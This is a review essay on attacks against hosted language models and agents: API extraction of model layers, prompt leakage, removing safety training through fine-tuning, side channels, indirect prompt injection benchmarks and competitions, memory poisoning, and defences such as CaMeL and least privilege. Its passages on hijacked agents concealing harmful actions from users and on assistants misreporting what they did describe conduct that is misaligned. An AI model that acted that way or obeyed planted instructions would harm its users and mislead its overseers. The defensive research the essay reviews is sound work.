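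Carlini and colleagues recovered W itself only for ada and babbage, and only up to an unknown transformation, because many different tables produce the same outputs when the layers before them change to match. W is also a small part of a model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. However, a few dollars' worth of ordinary queries revealed exact facts about a commercial model, and a model's width hints at its total size, which companies often keep secret.

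OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues propose several measures, and one of the milder ones is to forbid logit bias and probabilities in the same request. Customers could still use both features in separate requests, and the attack would cost about ten times as much. It would remain possible because an attacker can adjust the bias until the model outputs a different token. Without probabilities, their most precise method took 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but customers would lose a useful way to control a model's wording. A list of banned tokens would preserve part of that control.

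A provider can also distort the scores slightly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the output that hide the model's width, and examines the trade-off between this protection and output quality.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same leak and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. That figure is partly a guess, because their measurements showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and errors in the data would push the measurement up.

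They argue that providers should consider leaving the leak open because customers can use it too. The set of score lists that a model can produce works as a signature. If a customer's test prompts start getting different scores but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes as well, the provider has retrained or replaced the whole model. The same check could expose a company that resells an open model as its own, though a little fine-tuning would evade it.

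This argument is stronger than it may seem. The known harm to providers is that attackers can extract one layer of a model and learn its width, which providers would rather keep private. A customer who has tested a medical or legal product on one version of a model, meanwhile, has good reason to want to know when that version changes. Distorting the scores to hide the width would probably make checks for such changes less reliable. The argument would weaken if someone found a way to extract more layers.

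### Copying behaviour from text alone

An API that returns only text still allows the usual form of model extraction, in which the attacker trains a second model on the replies. The second model's parameters will be quite different from the original's, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants a cheaper product.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of an extraction attack, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student. After plain training on 1,000 replies, the student averaged 61.1% on six standard tests. Two of the other methods matched that score, and three did worse, at 55.8% to 59.1%.

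It is hard to tell how much of this ability came from copying. The student was a capable assistant before the experiment. With plain training, it scored 60.7% after 100 replies and 60.5% after 10,000, so most of the 61.1% probably reflects ability it already had. Training on more replies also made its answers more repetitive and less like the target's. At 10,000 replies, the share of repeated four-word sequences had risen from 12% to 46%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a determined company could copy a leading model with a better training method and millions of replies.

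The benchmark provides more evidence about defences, which it tested on a different pair of models, from the Qwen family. Three of the ten defences alter the replies so that a student model learns less from them. Across nine combinations of attack and defence, the largest loss was 3.5 percentage points. The other eight changes were within 1.1 points, and two of them were improvements.

Three more defences hide a statistical mark in the replies so that the owner can later look for it in a suspected copy. The marks mostly failed to carry over to the student model. One detector also gave a false positive that could mislead a court, reporting very strong evidence of a mark (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸) in a student trained only on unmarked replies.

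Another defence tries to detect copying by comparing a suspect model's answers to test questions with the original's. It ranked a true copy above a control model in only 2 of 12 pairs, where guessing would give 6. The sample was small, at seven models, and two of the four controls came from the same generation of the Qwen family as the target, so some resemblance was likely. But owners who want to prove copying will often have to test models from related families.

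The last three defences monitor incoming questions. The best of them comes from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026). The detector converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of recent questions with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. It sets its alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

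In the original tests, which used batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries were attack queries, and 59.0% when 5% were. In the later benchmark, it flagged every batch from an attack that generates its own queries, but none from an attack that draws natural-looking queries from a fixed pool.

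The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark used batches of only 50 questions. In the earlier paper, when 5% of the traffic was hostile, cutting the batch from 1,500 questions to 100 reduced the detection rate from 74.4% to 1.2% on five of the datasets. Larger batches might have caught some of the natural-looking attacks. But the method detects differences in subject matter and style, so it can't detect an attacker whose questions match those of ordinary customers, whatever the batch size.

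The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of the legitimate reference questions with attack queries, false alarms rose to 62.7%. An attacker already active while the provider collected its reference data could cause this unintentionally.

False alarms matter even at the lower rate. A service that receives 15 million questions a day would check 10,000 batches of 1,500 and wrongly flag about 30 of them. In a correctly flagged batch with 5% hostile traffic, 1,425 of the 1,500 questions are innocent, and the alarm doesn't show which 75 are hostile. An attacker can dilute the traffic this way by spreading the work over many accounts, as real copying campaigns have done with fraudulent accounts.

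Researchers are especially likely to look suspicious. Liu, Zhao and colleagues drew a fifth of their extraction questions from public datasets, including several routinely used to evaluate models. An academic who sends 10,000 test questions to compare two products therefore behaves much like an attacker. A provider that automatically closes flagged accounts would shut out some of the people who check its claims, so it is safer to have a person review those accounts.

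### System prompts

Operators often treat the system prompt as a secret, because a competitor who obtains it can reproduce much of the product by renting the same underlying model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests, which covered 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked their system prompts, a total of 1,064 out of 1,200.

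Few operators publish their prompts, so the researchers asked developers, where possible, to confirm that the leaked text was real and not invented by the model. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times, required consistent content in at least seven replies, and had two people review the case independently. A model can still repeat the same invented text, so the true figure for leaks may be somewhat lower. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt.

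*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% success rate in extracting hidden prompts from 41 commercial models, but it counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar descriptions. Only one result (2%), from Grok, was word for word. Another 29% were detailed descriptions, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model with no hidden prompt could plausibly produce the same generic answer every time.

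Their own data show why consistency is weak evidence. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. But the description obtained from Grok closely matched the prompt that its developer, xAI, had already published. Consistency also tracked accuracy well in controlled tests with known prompts. The method seems to work when there is a substantial prompt to find, but the 100% figure doesn't show how often there was one.

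Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helped very little. In the controlled tests, Zheng and colleagues scored how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. Across four leading models, the average score was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. A long instruction that described known extraction tactics lowered it to 0.59. On Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score.

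Stronger defences exist, but they make the application less useful. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences on open models and used a language model to score leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10. On Llama 3.1, the defences that added wording to the prompt kept usefulness above 7 but left leakage between 5.6 and 7.1. A defence that replaces the written prompt with learned numbers cut leakage to 1.1 but lowered usefulness to 4.4. Yang and colleagues' own method gives similar protection and scores about a third higher on usefulness. It requires access to the model's internals, so a platform could adopt it but a customer who rents a model through an API could not.

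Whether extracting a prompt is worthwhile depends on what it contains. All the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues examined revealed how the application worked, 2.9% contained personal details of the developer, and 1.6% (about 17 applications) contained access secrets such as API keys. One of these applications was a popular travel planner whose prompt included the key for a mapping service. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used that key at the developer's expense.

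A better defence would have kept the key out of the prompt. The shop in the earlier example can store its keys on its own server, which can call the other service and check whether a customer may see an order. A leaked prompt then reveals some text and a description of the tools, which might help someone plan a further attack but grants no access. Secrecy may still have some value for a business whose main asset is its prompt, but the business can't rely on it when leak rates are above 80%.

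All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but they disagree about how serious the problem is. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's public policy says that model safety issues don't fit well within a bug bounty programme because they are not discrete bugs that the company can fix directly.

### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning lets a customer change a model's parameters without seeing them. A law firm, for example, can use it to teach a model its house style. But a model's refusals also come from training, and further training can weaken them. Researchers have weakened the refusals of hosted models by fine-tuning them on small customer datasets. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as services and lists the removal of safety training through fine-tuning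 APIs among the known attacks.

The damage is at first limited to the customer's own copy of the model, so other customers' models keep their safeguards. It affects other people if the customer builds a public product on that copy or uses it to produce harmful material for them.

A provider can intervene by screening the examples a customer uploads for fine-tuning, testing the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, and running separate classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. Testing the model is probably more informative than screening the examples, because it measures the behaviour the provider cares about. The separate classifiers have the advantage that fine-tuning doesn't alter them.

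Each check has drawbacks. When a provider screens fine-tuning data, its software and sometimes its staff read material that a hospital or law firm may have promised to keep confidential. Tests delay every new version. An automatic screen could reject a poison control centre's legitimate examples because they look dangerous. Some companies might then move to an open-weight model, which they can fine-tune without screening.

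### Shared caches and response timing

Some leaks come from the system that runs the model and reveal information about other customers. Providers keep costs down by processing several customers' requests together and by storing work they expect to reuse. If many prompts begin with the same text, the server can store its calculations for that text and reuse them, so later replies start sooner.

If customers share one store, an attacker can use that difference in speed to test guesses about other customers' prompts. The attacker guesses how somebody else's prompt begins, sends that text and times the reply. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent the same text. This works best for confirming a suspicion, for example that another company uses a particular template, because a guess that differs near the start isn't sped up by the stored work. Zhou and colleagues cite studies that inferred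 other customers' prompts in this way.

Giving each customer a separate store closes this leak, but it affects customers who send few requests the most. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same 2,000-token template. The provider would process it once with a shared store, but 1,000 times with separate ones. A customer who sends 10,000 requests a day would hardly notice the one extra calculation, while a customer who sends a single request would pay full price and wait the full time. The provider could also share only text that is already public, such as its own standard instructions, and store everything else separately.

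An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a model's replies without an account. Many services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet, and if every packet holds one token, the sizes reveal roughly how long each token is. The sequence of lengths rules out most sentences, and the eavesdropper can use a language model to guess which of the rest is likely. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which researchers read encrypted replies from packet lengths. Padding every packet to the same size removes the clue but uses more bandwidth. Sending several tokens in each packet makes the clue less precise, but the text then appears in bursts.

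An attacker whose program runs on the same machine as the model can learn even more. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2020 study that recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers this way. Ordinary API customers don't have that access, but the attack could matter to a company that runs its model on rented hardware shared with strangers.

### Restrictions and outside checks

Providers can limit some features to certain users. Carlini and colleagues tried their attack only on models they had permission to test, and they deleted the data afterwards. A provider could extend this use of permission by limiting full probabilities to approved researchers and customers with a stated need. An attacker would then have to pass a check of identity and purpose as well as pay for queries. Applying would probably be harder for students and small companies than for large institutions.

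Approval works less well when the researcher wants to investigate the provider. Zhou and colleagues also treat the provider as a possible adversary that might substitute a cheaper model or misreport how many tokens a customer used. Only 13.3% of the studies in their review deal with whether customers get the model they pay for, with availability and cost, or with accountability, though they warn that their collection is not exhaustive. They also found that customers can't use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless that provider cooperates. The signature test by Finlayson and colleagues doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but it stops working if the provider withdraws the features it relies on.

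## Tests of AI agents that read hostile content

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text where somebody else's agent will read it. Unlike exploiting an API, this doesn't require the attacker to send any requests to the model. Because the agent acts with its user's access rights, tests have to measure what it does as well as what it writes.

### One instruction, several possible outcomes

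Suppose Maya's assistant can read her email and edit her calendar, and she asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One is a gardening newsletter from a stranger. A sentence halfway down asks AI assistants to add a Friday reminder to water the office fern. The model receives Maya's request and the newsletter in the same stream of tokens. It usually treats the sentence as part of the newsletter, but occasionally it follows the instruction and calls the calendar tool. The calendar service checks the assistant's credential and Maya's permissions. Both are valid, so it adds the reminder.

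The calendar service worked correctly. It checked whether Maya was allowed to edit her calendar, but it could not check whether she wanted this edit. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission told it to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

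The stranger's effort is the same whatever the assistant can do. The possible damage depends on the permissions Maya has granted.

| What the assistant may do | Worst result if it obeys a planted instruction |
|---|---|
| Read email | A false or incomplete summary |
| Read email and edit the calendar | Invented, moved or deleted appointments |
| Read and send email | Private messages forwarded to a stranger, or the hostile text passed on to colleagues |
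| Read email and pay invoices | Lost money |

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) draws the same contrast between an agent that can only read a calendar and one that can email customers or move money. Its headline claim that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document is less reliable. The industry review behind it scored 100 agents on their exposure, potential damage and defences, and the 11% is the share that had both high exposure and strong defences. An agent with little exposure would fall outside that group however safe it was.

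### Benchmarks with simulated tools

The standard laboratory test is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, and gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a document. The researchers paired these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and planted each attacker's instructions in something the agent would read during the task. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

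The benchmark measures the share of tasks an agent finishes without an attack, the share it finishes under attack, and the attack success rate. The success rate means little without the other two, because an agent that does nothing, or is too weak to complete the attacker's task, also looks safe. GPT-4o, then a leading model, finished 69% of the tasks when it was not attacked. A standard attack hijacked it in roughly half of the test cases.

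AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, which limits what a good score can show. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, used the benchmark to study what it calls agent hijacking and concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new attack written by a red team (people hired to attack a system) succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent, so the 11% mostly reflected the weakness of the older attacks. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

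*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes tests in 21 scenarios where an attacking model sees the agent's replies and changes its approach between rounds. The success rate was 0–1% when counting only the attacker's first turn.

Newer benchmarks also use longer tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) combines 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tests 19 models in 41,824 runs. That is close to the 42,560 possible combinations, so each model seems to have faced nearly every pairing of task and attack once, and the results describe single attempts. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed the agent's behaviour, and more capable models were not necessarily safer. Agents rarely refused a planted instruction outright, so users may get no warning even when an attack fails.

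### Competitions with prizes

Because fixed attacks go out of date, the AI security company Gray Swan pays people to invent new ones. In the competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.3%, and most agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. These figures include direct attacks by the user as well as indirect injection through planted content.

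*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition that tested only planted content. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. Each participant filled in one marked space, such as the body of a marketing email, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, participants had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. They could try repeatedly and see the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging.

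Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and participants succeeded against it at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard and received the same number of attempts, about 324, a 0.5% rate would have produced at least one success in about 30 of them. The successes were therefore concentrated in a few scenarios, and an operator whose product resembles one of those scenarios faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

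In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The headline rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% of attempts and concealed it in roughly a quarter of those. The agent's log of actions would usually reveal the hijack, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for most people to check.

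The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds a way to attack a strong model can therefore probably attack weaker ones too, and can share the method with people who could not have found it themselves.

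Attackers in the competition had advantages that criminals rarely have. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action the agent had to take. Someone who sends Maya a newsletter doesn't know what she will ask her assistant or which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

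In other respects, the competition may have understated the danger. Attackers could not build up a deception over several turns. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, while a criminal who can redirect a company's payments could have reason to spend months on an attack. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them more or less vulnerable than the products people use. In the one model tested both ways, Kimi K2, reasoning lowered the success rate of the rerun attacks from 35% to 30%.

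A competition also cannot show how many people attempt such attacks for profit, or what they choose to steal. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These websites show that some people attempt such attacks, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many agents read the pages and how many paid.

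Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a newer three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The bug bounty should give a better picture of finished products, because a harness can block actions that the model alone would take. The developers of several tested models sponsor the contests and helped write up the 2026 results. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled the order of the models to limit bias.

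### Scores from developers and security companies

Developers now publish injection results for new models, but often for different numbers of tries. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, come from a Gray Swan test with unusually strong attacks. The attack success rate was 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. In the competition, where many attempts were poor, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

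According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. The failure rates are therefore 2.87% and 0.01%, a difference of almost 300 times. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap makes sense because an assistant can refuse a user who tries to override the operator's rules, whereas it has to keep using an email while ignoring the injected instructions.

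Security companies' own comparisons reach widely different conclusions. Taktile (2026) simulated a loan or insurance underwriting process and found that OpenAI's GPT models resisted 99.6% of attacks on average. Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models in 147 business scenarios in *ENT-IPI Bench* and found that every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

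All three companies have a commercial interest in the results, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Taktile was testing its own system for tagging untrusted content, and a low failure rate helps it argue that underwriting agents are ready for use. Alice, which published ENT-IPI Bench, and PromptArmor work in AI security, so they benefit from alarming results. PromptArmor looked for attacks that work, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but can't show how well a typical attack would do.

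These benchmarks are hard to compare because they differ in tasks, tools, attacks and scoring. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables. To isolate the effect of the model, for example, a tester gives two models the same task, tools and attacker's goal, so that any difference in the outcome must come from the model. Adaptive attacks complicate this because they are tailored to each model, so the models no longer face the same attack. The fairest solution is probably to test each model against the same attacker with the same number of tries.

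Some tests use live products instead of simulated tools. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a trial in which consumer assistants opened a page containing a hidden instruction. The testers checked their server's logs to see which assistants had fetched pages, because earlier tests had shown that assistants misreport what they do. One of the twelve followed the instruction, and three warned the user. The result is weak evidence about agents that can make payments or send email, because the assistants were only reading a page and, with so few products, one more failure would have doubled the failure rate.

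### Instructions that stay in memory

Many agents save notes between conversations. If the newsletter causes Maya's assistant to save a false note that she wants all her meetings moved to Fridays, deleting the email won't remove the note. Weeks later, the assistant may retrieve it and treat it as Maya's own wish. The log of that later conversation would contain no hostile email, so someone investigating the strange bookings would have to trace where the note came from.

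An attacker may not need to plant a document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and put malicious records into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. The danger is greatest when several users share one memory, because one user's queries can then affect another's answers. The rate of harmful actions can't be higher than 98.2% and is probably lower, because the agent must also retrieve the record later and act on it.

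Poisoned documents in a company's search index work similarly. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five texts per targeted question to a collection of millions, and the model gave their chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size offered little protection because a search retrieves only the few texts closest to the question, and the researchers wrote theirs to match it. An attacker must be able to add documents, which is easy if the index covers public web pages and much harder if only a few employees can edit it.

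Researchers have studied attacks that persist from one session to another less than attacks that take effect immediately. In the 116 papers that Chu reviewed, no benchmark tested persistent attacks. Chu alone sorted the papers into categories, so the exact counts are uncertain, but neither AgentDojo nor the Gray Swan competition tests them, so an agent can get an excellent score on either while saving every planted note it reads.

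### Training agents to ignore planted instructions

Developers commonly attack their own agent with an automated tool, collect the attacks that work, and train the agent to finish its task despite them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool with more successes provides better training, using two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small open models.

Each tool attacked the models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection in two ways. One trained the model to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack, and the other used reinforcement learning to reward it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they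 tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo cases. The table shows each agent's worst result across the three and how many of 97 tasks it finished without an attack.

| Model and training method | Hijacked cases out of 40: RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked cases out of 40: PISmith's attacks | Tasks finished out of 97: before training | Tasks finished: RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks finished: PISmith's attacks |
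|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 60 | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 39 | 29 | 25 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 39 | 15 | 16 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on the other tool's attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summarised this by saying that more training attacks left agents easier to hijack, but they were not easier to hijack than untrained agents. Zorz notes that the researchers picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

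The evidence for the general claim is weak. On Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those comparisons can't show much about the effect of quantity. On Qwen3-4B, training on the larger collection gave much worse results under one method and slightly better results under the other. Even the gap between 19 and 11 cases falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The tools also differ in ways other than the number of attacks they find. A cleaner experiment would train one agent on all of PISmith's attacks and another on a random half of them.

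The explanation He and colleagues propose is still plausible. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for repeating it as for finding a new one. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, which can change while the method stays the same. To check this, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20. A new tool that was also rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60.

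Agents trained with this tool and a revised method, together called PIPETTE, did much better. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries hijacked 0% to 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B also finished 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than before training. The attackers in these tests used a small model to write their text, though, and a skilled person might do better. Meta's SecAlign-70B was also specially trained to resist planted instructions, but in the Gray Swan competition it was in a group of open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

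Training can also make an agent overcautious. After training with the copying method, Llama-8B was hijacked in only 6 to 8 cases, but it finished just 15 or 16 ordinary tasks, down from 39. Some of its apparent security may come from doing less overall.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a separate model that reads each email or web page before the agent does and blocks anything suspicious. It is easy to add to an existing product because the agent doesn't change. In the original AgentDojo tests, a detector cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from roughly 50% to 8%. However, the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished fell from 69% to 41%, largely because the detector flagged harmless content the agent needed.

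Correct detections, like false alarms, can stop an agent from completing its task. Zorz notes that a detector such as PromptGuard discards any email it flags. If a real invoice also contains a planted instruction, the user's bill goes unpaid. Removing only the planted instruction would preserve the task, but the detector would then have to find exactly where the instruction begins and ends.

*INFUSE* found that chat safety classifiers transferred badly to instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. Those classifiers look for dangerous topics, and a request to forward a file contains none. The most effective single measure in the same benchmark was instructional hardening, which adds warnings and rules to the agent's own instructions. It is easy to try, although its effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated both detectors and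 prompt-based defences, so neither is enough for an agent that can do serious harm.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A third approach accepts that the model may believe a planted instruction and limits what can follow. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to send Tom the restaurant address from Ana's last email. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

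1. A planning model sees Maya's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Ana's last email, extracts an address and sends it to Tom.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, that software checks a policy. For example, it may allow a message only if the recipient came from Maya or her contacts.

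If Ana's email contains an instruction to forward Maya's inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The email can still supply the wrong address, and Tom may end up at the wrong restaurant. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but it doesn't ensure that the information in an email is true.

The design makes the assistant somewhat less flexible. Maya may want the assistant to follow whatever instructions are in Ana's email, but the planner can't write a program for that without reading the email. On AgentDojo, CaMeL finished 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an agent without the defence finished 84%. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that lets the assistant email anyone would give little protection.

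FIDES, Progent and several similar systems also put the controls outside the model, and some reportedly allow almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. More recent work deals with groups of agents, where a hijacked agent can pass hostile text to another as if it were a normal request. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes an October 2026 preprint by James Peters-Gill and colleagues that extends CaMeL to such groups. The extended version had an attack success rate of 0% on one benchmark. On another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with separate safeguards. This drop comes from coordinating the safeguards, and the total drop compared with unprotected agents could be larger.

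| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (PIPETTE) | 40 weak cases, about 250 tries each | 0–10%, depending on the model | 62% before, 65% after (Qwen3-4B) |
| Detector | GPT-4o on AgentDojo, fixed attack | Roughly half before, 8% after | 69% before, 41% after |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | None of those its policies cover | 84% without it, 77% with it |
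| Multi-CaMeL | Two benchmarks for groups of agents | 0% on the first | 3.2 points fewer on the second than with separate safeguards |

The tests used different models and attacks, so the table doesn't show which defence is best. It does suggest that a defence can protect an agent well without making it fail many more tasks. For an agent that can move money, a design like CaMeL has the advantage that its limits hold even when an attacker finds a phrase that completely fools the model, which success rates don't measure. Training is more useful against false summaries and wrong addresses, which those limits don't prevent.

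Operators can apply the same principle without a new architecture by giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, a practice security engineers call least privilege. If Maya only wants summaries, her assistant doesn't need to edit the calendar. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session unless a person approves its actions. The properties are access to private data or sensitive systems, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

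Maya's assistant has all three properties, since it reads private email, some of it from strangers, and can edit her calendar. Under the rule, it would need her approval before moving or deleting an appointment. Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security, the researcher in Poireault's article, uses a narrower version in which the third property is external communication alone. Fogel warns that attacks have worked with only two of the three, and describes attacks that a list of approved commands made easier because it already included everything the attacker needed.

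### Asking the user first

Human approval lets an agent keep a dangerous tool if the user notices when a request is wrong. Suppose an assistant asks Maya to approve 50 actions a day, and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. She would see one hostile request every 200 working days, after approving 9,999 legitimate ones. By then she has probably stopped reading the requests. If she spent ten seconds on each, the checks would take more than eight minutes a day, and she might switch them off.

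Asking users for permission less often helps by giving them more reason to take each request seriously. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent, or confining it to chosen files and network addresses, reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use because the agent could act freely inside those limits.

The content of a permission request matters too. The actions in the Gray Swan scenarios were related to the user's task, so many would have looked routine. If Maya's assistant asked for permission to mark twelve emails as read, she would probably agree, even if one of them was about a contract deadline. A request that named that email and showed that the instruction came from a stranger's newsletter would give her a real chance to refuse. To write such a request, the assistant needs a reliable record of where each instruction came from. CaMeL's software keeps such a record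 for the data it handles, but a model that explains its own actions may repeat the attacker's explanation of them.

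## Measurements of attacks on live services, and surveys of organisations

Honeypots are decoy services that record what people try to do to them unprompted. Researchers can also scan for unprotected servers, search web pages for planted instructions, or ask companies what incidents they have had. These methods count very different things, but headlines often call all of them attacks.

### Four decoys over 84 days

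*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot study from the Technical University of Denmark. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program that runs language models on the user's own hardware and requires no login by default. Two ran in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. None had a language model behind it. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests, repeated phrases on demand and did simple arithmetic.

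Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the request sought | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the service or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, creation, upload or deletion of models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

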